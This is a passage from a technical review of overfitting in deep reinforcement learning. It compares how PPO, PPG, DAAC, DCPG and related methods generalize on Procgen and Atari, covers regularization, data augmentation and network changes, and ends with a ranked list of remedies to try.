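Researchers accept this risk because the value error is a useful training signal. Its gradients are denser and less noisy than those of the policy term, especially when the agent learns from pixels.

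### Signs of memorized values

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents, each with one network shared by the policy and value function, on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels and had a larger value error at the end of training. The agents with the most accurate values therefore generalized worst in these games, although more accurate values usually accompany better play in a single environment.

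This correlation doesn't show that accurate values cause overfitting, because the number of levels could produce both trends. Adding levels makes values harder to memorize and also gives the policy more varied practice. A cleaner test would compare agents trained on the same number of levels but with different value errors.

The predictions within a single episode are more direct evidence. In *Ninja* the reward comes only at the end, so the true value rises steadily as the agent approaches the goal. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly, although it couldn't see how much of the level was left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. Raileanu and Fergus found the same contrast in example levels from three other games, including *CoinRun*.

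They also tested how backgrounds affect the network's output by giving each of 1,000 screens from training levels ten new backgrounds and measuring the change. The features and predicted values of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels changed more than those of agents trained with the methods described below. The action probabilities did not differ clearly between the methods. Because several Procgen buttons have the same effect, differences in action probabilities are hard to interpret, so it is unclear whether the backgrounds changed how the agents played.

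### Separating the actor from the critic

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that, in Procgen, the obvious remedy of giving the actor and the critic separate networks deprives the policy of features it needs. In many games, the agents made no progress.

Cobbe and colleagues designed Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) to improve sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given number of steps. They saw two problems with sharing a network between the policy and the value function. The two objectives interfere with each other, and both have to reuse the data equally often. When they varied data reuse separately for each, the policy did best with a single pass over each batch, while extra value training generally helped.

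PPG uses two networks and alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains the networks separately on fresh experience for 32 rounds. In the auxiliary phase, an extra output on the policy network learns to predict values for all the screens from those rounds, by minimizing

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{aux}}(s) - V^{\text{target}})^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)\big].$$

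The KL term penalizes changes in the action probabilities from their values before the auxiliary phase, so the policy network gains features from value training while its behaviour stays nearly the same. PPG learned faster than PPO in almost every Procgen game. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance.

By Raileanu and Fergus's argument, PPG should still overfit, because it trains the policy network to predict values. Their method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic or DAAC, trains it to predict the advantage of each action instead. The policy network maximizes

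$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s,a) - \hat A)^2\big],$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage calculated with the help of a separate value network. That network can memorize as much as it likes, because its features never reach the policy.

The two *Ninja* levels show why the advantage might be safer. Standing still for one step at the start delays the reward by one step, which lowers the expected return by 0.1%, or 0.0098 in the black level and 0.0095 in the blue one. The values differ by 0.25 and the advantages by only 0.0003, so telling the levels apart would do very little to improve a network's advantage predictions.

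A second method, Invariant DAAC or IDAAC, also tries to remove information about how far the episode has progressed. Another small network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability $D$ that the first screen came earlier. The policy network trains to keep the discriminator guessing, by minimizing

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D).$$

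This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $D$ is one half. If the discriminator is 90% sure, the loss is 1.20.

### Results on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus used Procgen's easy protocol, with ten runs per game. These are the returns in six of the 16 games.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new levels | PPG, training | PPG, new levels | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigFish* | 9.2 | 3.7 | 19.9 | 11.2 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
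| *Plunder* | 6.1 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| *StarPilot* | 29.0 | 24.9 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| *Ninja* | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| *Heist* | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| *Maze* | 9.1 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Over all 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100, PPG averaged 144.5 on training levels and 152.2 on new ones, while IDAAC averaged 132.2 and 163.7. PPG did better on training levels and IDAAC on new ones, as one would expect if predicting values speeds up learning but somewhat hurts generalization. The clearest case is *BigFish*, where the two methods did about equally well on training levels, but PPG scored 8.7 points lower on new levels and IDAAC only 3.3 points lower.

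Other games fit the explanation less well. In *Heist* and *Maze*, IDAAC's gap is small mainly because it played the training levels worse than PPO. In *Ninja*, the source of the example, IDAAC's gap is 2.1 and PPO's is 1.4, so IDAAC improved the scores without reducing overfitting.

The discriminator also added little on average, since DAAC alone scored 162.3 on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus expect the discriminator to help most in games where the agent sees only part of the level, has to reach a goal, and plays levels of varying length.

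They also tested which parts of DAAC matter. One variant kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict values, and another added advantage prediction to an ordinary shared network. Both did worse than DAAC in most games. Neither variant used separate networks without any extra prediction, but a later study made that comparison.

### Updating the critic less often

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also concluded that critics memorize, but their remedy keeps the shared network. They measured what they call stiffness. If $g(s)$ is the gradient of the value error for state $s$, the stiffness between two states is

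$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s) \cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}.$$

A critic's stiffness between two states is close to 1 if an update that corrects the value of one state also corrects the other, and negative if it makes the other worse. In PPG agents, stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose to 200. Moon and colleagues infer that the critic increasingly memorizes each state's value separately, because it gets fewer examples from each level.

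This seems to contradict Raileanu and Fergus, who found the clearest signs of memorization with the fewest levels. But they used at least 200 levels, while Moon and colleagues used at most 200. The measures also differ. A critic can be bad at generalizing from one state to another and still have a low error on levels it has replayed thousands of times.

Lowering the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, or penalizing large predictions, improved average scores on both training and new levels. But the predictions then levelled off too early, so Moon and colleagues looked for a constraint that would weaken as training went on.

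Their method, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), keeps the value predictions almost unchanged while the policy trains and updates them only in occasional phases, using much more data. The critic therefore underestimates the agent's improving returns early in training and catches up later. The table gives average scores on new levels, scaled so that PPO scores 100 in each study.

| Method | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
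|---|---|---|
| PPG | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| DCPG | not tested | 184.5 |

DAAC outperformed PPG in Raileanu and Fergus's original study but scored lower than PPG in the later study by Moon and colleagues. Moon and colleagues used the same settings for all games and state that the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, though Raileanu and Fergus list only one group of settings for Procgen. The difference was largest in *Plunder*, where DAAC scored 20.7 in the original study and 5.6 in the later one. DAAC's original lead over PPG is therefore weak evidence that predicting advantages generalizes better than predicting values.

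DCPG's result is a bigger problem for the original explanation, because DCPG outperformed both methods with separate actor and critic networks even though its own actor and critic share one. Moon and colleagues also tried a version with an additional critic, which trained as aggressively as PPG's and was used only to compute advantages, while the delayed critic shaped the policy's features. This version also beat PPG, so part of the benefit comes from better features.

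*PPG Reloaded* (2023) similarly suggests that PPG benefited from keeping the policy stable during its auxiliary phases and from the variety of the data in them. PPG's success did not depend on heavy reuse of data for value training or on making those phases infrequent.

### What each network stores

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) used mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to study the features inside agents' networks. The table shows how the information in these features changed when PPO agents in Procgen had separate actor and critic networks instead of a shared one.

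| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens followed one another | −96% | +324% |

The first row supports Raileanu and Fergus. Once the actor and critic were separated, the critic stored more about the identity of the level and the actor stored less. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the reason with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line, where the ideal features for acting are useless for predicting return, and vice versa. To act well, the agent only has to know whether the current part is defective, but to predict its return, it has to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level.

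They also give an upper limit on the generalization gap,

$$\mathrm{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A; L)$ is the information about them in the actor's features, and $D$ is a constant at least twice as large as any value. Since this is only a ceiling, an actor that stores less about its levels need not have a smaller gap.

However, PPG's actor kept 75.5% of the level information available on the screen, against 65.2% for ordinary PPO with a shared network, yet PPG scored higher. Garcin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing information about value that holds in every level, such as a nearby goal meaning a high value, from information specific to one level, such as the black background in *Ninja*. When they varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase, performance improved only with large and varied batches, which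 favour the information that holds in every level. Training a policy network to predict values is therefore not harmful in itself.

Garcin and colleagues also found that adding advantage prediction to PPO with separate networks had no noticeable effect. Separate networks without it beat the shared network on both training and new levels, which conflicts with the earlier finding that plain separation fails. This is probably because they gave the critic nine passes over each batch and the actor one, as in DAAC. Much of DAAC's gain may have come from this unequal training rather than from advantage prediction.

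The critic still influences the actor after the two are separated, because it supplies the advantages that steer the policy. Garcin and colleagues found that the actor's features contained more information about value, even though nothing trained them to. The agent visited screens that carried more of this information, while the share that the actor kept hardly changed.

### Telling the critic which level it is in

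A critic without level information has a different problem, which *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with an example. Suppose an easy and a hard level look the same to the critic, and three actions return 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. A policy that picks all three equally often averages 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, but the critic predicts 0.55 for both.

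| Level and action | Return | Advantage, using the level's own value | Advantage, using the shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, best action | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Easy, worst action | 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
| Hard, best action | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.15 |
| Hard, worst action | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.55 |

With the shared value, an update makes the worst action more probable when the agent tries it in the easy level, and the best action less probable when the agent tries it in the hard one. These errors cancel out on average. Liu and colleagues prove that in simple problems of this kind the policy reaches the same optimum with either value, but learning can be much slower and less steady with the shared one.

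They therefore gave the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number identifying the current level. Their two designs raised the average score on unseen levels across the 16 Procgen games by 40.8% and 21.2%. On new terrain for a simulated two-legged walker, the designs raised the average return from 90.7 to 190.4 and 155.6. New levels have no such number, but this does no harm because the actor plays without the critic after training. As with EDE, the gains may come partly from better learning.

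*WCM* (2026) reports a hint of critic overfitting in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. With one training method, performance outside the training conditions dropped late in training. When the researchers replaced all the critic's predictions with zero, the robots did better in unfamiliar conditions at a similar level of performance in familiar ones. This is a single comparison, and *WCM* says only that the critic may be responsible.

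### Overfitting on a single task

Researchers also speak of value overfitting when an agent has only one task and there are no new levels to test it on. The agents in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns Q-values from stored past steps. Running many network updates per step makes sense when steps are hard to collect, as on a real robot, but too many updates often make the agent worse.

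Li and colleagues tested several explanations for why extra updates hurt performance, mainly on a simulated swimming fish, with 1 to 20 updates per step. They first replayed the recorded experience of a successful agent to rule out poor exploration, and the extra updates still hurt performance. Shuffling the recording to remove changes in the data over time made no difference. Overestimated values for untried actions were associated with poor results in some tasks but not in the fish task.

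The best indicator was the held-out error, measured on transitions (single recorded steps) that the agent had not trained on. The error is the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. With more updates, the held-out error rose, while the error on the training data mostly fell. Li and colleagues then used several measures to choose among four update rates and ranked the chosen agents from 1 (best) to 4. On the fish task, agents chosen by held-out error had an average rank of 1.36, against 2.2 to 2.4 for the other measures. Over seven tasks the lead was much smaller, at 1.61 against 1.70 to 1.82. Li and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting is hard to measure when the targets keep changing, and that untried actions may contribute to overfitting.

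One remedy for overfitting is to train several agents with different forms of regularization on the same data and choose actions with the agent that has the lowest error on held-out transitions. This often matched or beat the best single form of regularization, but it doesn't test generalization to new levels. The held-out transitions come from the task the agent is training on, so an agent that memorized routes through five mazes could have accurate values for every held-out step in those mazes and still fail in a sixth.

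## Reducing the gap with a fixed set of levels

The most dependable way to reduce overfitting is to train on more levels with more variety, but often no more are available. The *Sonic* researchers had 47 training levels, and a warehouse robot may have only a handful of floor plans to train on. In such cases, the developer has to change the training method or the network.

### Less overfitting or better learning

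As with the exploration methods, a remedy may raise held-out scores mainly by speeding up learning. Recording the training score as well helps to distinguish faster learning from better generalization.

| Training score | Held-out score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Higher | The agent overfits less |
| Higher | Higher by a similar amount | The agent learns better and overfits as much as before |
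| Lower | Higher | The agent memorizes less and relies more on general rules |
| Lower | Lower | The remedy is too strong, though the gap may still shrink |

The first row is ambiguous when the training score is already close to the maximum, because better learning can barely raise it. Researchers with a level generator can also compare the agents after training on unlimited levels. If a remedy helps just as much in that setting, it mainly improves learning.

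When the set of levels is fixed, holding some out leaves fewer for training. One solution is to split 200 levels into five groups of 40 and, for each remedy, train five agents, each without one of the groups. The average score on the held-out groups shows which remedy works best, and the final agent can then train on all 200 levels. Choosing among many remedies this way inflates the best remedy's score, so a few other levels should stay out of the whole process for a final test.

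### Six remedies in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tried six remedies on 500 CoinRun levels. The unmodified IMPALA agent solved 99% of those levels and 80% of new ones.

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss | Narrowed the gap, best at $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ |
| Dropout | Switches off a random share of the network's units during training | Narrowed the gap less, best at a share of 0.1 |
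| Batch normalization | Rescales each layer's outputs by the average and spread of the current batch | Clear gain on new levels |
| Image masking | Covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours | Clear gain on new levels |
| Random actions | Sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one | Larger gain than any of the above |
| Higher entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions | About the same gain as random actions |

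The agents with random actions or a higher entropy bonus learned more slowly than those with a weight penalty, so they trained for 512 million steps, twice as long. Some of their lead may come from the longer training. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because the dropout agents also trained for 512 million steps and gained less than the agents with a weight penalty.

Combining the weight penalty, batch normalization and masking worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspect that these remedies address similar causes of overfitting. They had little success combining either form of randomness with the other remedies and did not know why.

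A remedy for overfitting can look useless because the other hyperparameters no longer suit it. In the CoinRun experiments of Song, Du and Jackson (2019), *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, agents trained with random actions did well only within a narrower range of batch sizes than agents trained without them. In an artificial task, a lower discount factor gave better test scores when the environment was deterministic, and a higher one did when it was noisy.

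### Why randomness helped in CoinRun but not in the mazes

These gains seem to conflict with the maze experiments, where sticky actions and random starts did not prevent memorization. The conflict arises partly because the two studies measured different things. With the added randomness, the maze agents could mostly still fit random rewards, but their held-out scores in ordinary mazes rose somewhat. Cobbe and colleagues measured scores on ordinary levels, so their results don't show that the agents had lost the ability to memorize.

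The tasks also differ in what they reward. Because the maze rewards were random, the agents had no rule about the objects to learn, so noise couldn't encourage them to learn one. CoinRun has a rule that works on every level, and noise makes a memorized sequence of jumps less reliable than that rule.

The noise also had different effects in the two games. A repeated action usually left the maze agent one square off its route, where the right move was often the same. In CoinRun, a mistimed jump changes the character's height and speed and what the screen shows for many steps afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues also tried several amounts of noise, while the maze agents trained with only one repeat probability, 0.25. Neither study tried both kinds of noise on both games, so the explanations based on task and noise remain untested. Cobbe and colleagues expect randomness to help less in games that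 are already highly random.

### Regularization on Atari

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with a weight penalty of $10^{-4}$ and dropout of 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the layer after them. Both the plain and the regularized agents trained on the default flavour with sticky actions. The table shows the scores on that flavour and then on an altered one.

| Game and change | Plain DQN | Regularized DQN |
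|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, cars change speed | 31.4 → 15.8 | 25.9 → 20.6 |
| *Freeway*, more and faster traffic | 31.4 → 0.2 | 25.9 → 5.8 |
| *Hero*, starts at level 5 | 9,034 → 82 | 6,506 → 117 |
| *Breakout*, hidden bricks | 72.5 → 43.4 | 34.1 → 31.0 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields | 699 → 259 | 623 → 456 |
| *Space Invaders*, moving shields and a wider ship | 699 → 140 | 623 → 146 |

In *Freeway*, the regularized agents played the default flavour worse and the altered ones better, as one would expect if they overfitted less. In *Breakout*, the difference between the two flavours fell from 29.1 points to 3.1, but only because the agents got worse at both. The gain in *Space Invaders* with moving shields looks large but is uncertain, because the standard deviation over five runs was 221.

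The *Freeway* results are probably a little optimistic because Farebrother and colleagues tried many regularization strengths on that game and chose between them using scores on two of the altered flavours that also appear in the final results. They then used the same settings in the other games, with less success.

Regularization helped more when the agents could train on the new flavour. Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned the networks by continuing to train them for 50 million frames on each of nine altered flavours. The regularized networks outscored the unregularized ones on all nine. On the *Hero* flavour that starts at level 5, they scored 4,105, compared with 497 for the unregularized networks. They also outscored agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames on six of the nine flavours, but not on this *Hero* flavour, where the agents trained from scratch scored 5,027. These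 results matter to developers whose agents can keep learning on new levels, but they provide little evidence about zero-shot performance.

### Training on altered images

Data augmentation can add variety without adding levels. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) altered the screens in each training batch and left the learning algorithm unchanged. The table shows returns on new levels of three Procgen games after PPO trained on 200 levels for 20 million steps. A random convolution changes the screen's colours by passing it through a filter with random weights.

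| Alteration | *BigFish* | *StarPilot* | *Jumper* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Coloured rectangles | 3.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |
| Random colour shift | 1.5 | 20.6 | 5.9 |
| Rotation | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| Random convolution | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

Agents trained with crops on 100 levels of *BigFish* scored 5.4, more than plain PPO agents trained on 200. No alteration helped in *Jumper* with 200 levels, and Laskin and colleagues note that its new levels differ mainly in layout, which altered images don't imitate. In a version of *CoinRun* whose new levels had unfamiliar backgrounds and characters, changes of colour helped more than crops did. The best alteration is therefore one that imitates how the new levels will differ. These are all held-out scores, so they can't show how much of the gain came from better learning.

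Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this simple approach can break PPO. If $f(s)$ is the altered screen, PPO's ratio of an action's new probability to its old one becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

so it mixes two different screens. Suppose the agent went left with probability 0.6, and the same network gives "left" a probability of 0.9 on the recoloured screen. The ratio is 1.5 before any learning has taken place. With the usual limit of 1.2, PPO treats the action as already reinforced enough and learns nothing from a good move.

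An agent that learns action values has a related problem. DQN's training target includes its own estimate of the next screen's value, so altering that screen can change the target even though the true value is the same. Flipping the image left to right is worse. If the agent earned a reward by moving right, the flipped screen shows the goal on the left, but the stored action is still "right". Mild changes can still work well. When Laskin and colleagues added random crops to Soft Actor-Critic, which also learns action values, its score on a simulated walking task rose from 42 to 918. The agent was tested in the same environment it trained in, so the higher score is evidence of better learning but not of less overfitting.

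Raileanu and colleagues keep the altered screens out of PPO's main objective and use them only in two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\left(\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2\right).$$

The first penalty grows when the action probabilities differ between the two screens, and the second grows when the values differ. The table lists average scores over the 16 Procgen games as a percentage of PPO's, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game.

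| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Altered screens fed straight to PPO, best alteration for each game | 109 | 131 |
| Two penalties, best alteration for each game | 120 | 138 |
| Two penalties, automatic choice of alteration | 119 | 140 |
| Two penalties, crops in every game | 113 | 133 |
| Two penalties, random choice of alteration | 100 | 103 |

The automatic version treats choosing an alteration as an exploration problem and favours alterations that have recently led to high returns in training, so it needs no held-out levels. This is useful because the best alteration is hard to guess. For example, *Ninja* and *Jumper* look alike, but colour shifts worked best in *Ninja* and random convolutions in *Jumper*.

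The scores here are scaled so that PPO gets 100 on both training and held-out levels, which hides the gap. With the automatic method's average gains, an agent that had scored 10 in training and 6 on new levels would score 11.9 and 8.4, and its gap would fall from 4 to 3.5. If it had scored 10 and 4, the gap would grow from 6 to 6.3. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better learning rather than a smaller gap. There is also direct evidence that agents trained with the automatic method rely less on irrelevant details. When Raileanu and colleagues changed only the background, the action probabilities shifted by 0.25 on average for PPO and 0.16 for the automatic method, on a scale where 0 means no change.

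### Changing the network

The larger IMPALA network beat Nature-CNN on new CoinRun levels after training on either 500 or unlimited levels, so it overfits less and learns better. Wider versions did even better on Procgen, where Cobbe and colleagues divided the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ when they multiplied the number of channels by $k$.

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) improved the IMPALA network by making it smaller. At twice the standard width, the network's last convolutional layer produces 64 feature maps of 8 by 8 numbers. The usual design flattens these into 4,096 numbers and connects each one to 256 units, which takes about 1.05 million of the network's 1.44 million weights. Impoola instead averages each map, which leaves 64 numbers and reduces the whole network to 409,000 weights.

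On Procgen's easy setting, Impoola and the flattening network had similar scores on the training levels, but Impoola did better on new ones, so it overfitted less. Impoola also did better with unlimited levels, and with DQN it raised the training scores too, so some of the gain comes from better learning. Averaging discards the positions of objects on the screen, which makes the agent's choices less sensitive to them. That can be a disadvantage when the view always centres on the character, because an object's position on the screen then shows where it is relative to the character. The flattening network did better in *CoinRun* and *Ninja*, especially early in training, but its advantage disappeared on the hard setting.

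Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues then gave both networks sharper images of the same scenes in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026). At four times the standard network width, Impoola's normalized gap narrowed from about 0.30 with 48 by 48 pixel images to 0.23 with 112 by 112, while training scores changed little. Impoola's best score on new levels was 0.67, against 0.53 for the best flattening network, which gained little from sharper images. Improvements were largest in games with small moving objects, such as *Dodgeball* and *StarPilot*. Training took about 2.7 times as long with 112 by 112 images as with the standard 64 by 64.

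Larger networks don't help every algorithm. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) modified VSOP, an actor-critic method that uses dropout to explore. They gave the network the last 8 screens instead of one and replaced its filters with ones that also span time. A second version used 16 screens and twice as many channels. The average normalized score on new levels rose from 0.42 with the original network to 0.64 with the larger version. They reported no training scores, so the gain may come mostly from better learning rather than a smaller gap. The first version's changes did not help PPO and hurt it in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too little new information for a larger network to use, and that a larger network is more likely to memorize repeated data, but they didn't test this.

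### What to try, in order

1. Test the saved agent on its training levels and on held-out ones, and compare both scores with random play. If the training score is poor, train for longer before trying anything else.
2. Test checkpoints from earlier in training. If the held-out score peaked and then fell, stop training earlier.
3. Retrain with a higher entropy bonus or some random actions, and separately with a weight penalty of about $10^{-4}$. Try a few batch sizes with each.
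4. Replace the flattening step with averaging, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't lengthen training. If the view centres on the character, compare both versions.
5. Add altered screens through the two penalties, starting with crops or with whatever is most likely to differ in new levels.
6. Widen the network or sharpen the images, if the computing budget allows.
7. Change the algorithm, for example by separating the actor from the critic or adding an exploration method. This takes the most work, and the results vary most from game to game.
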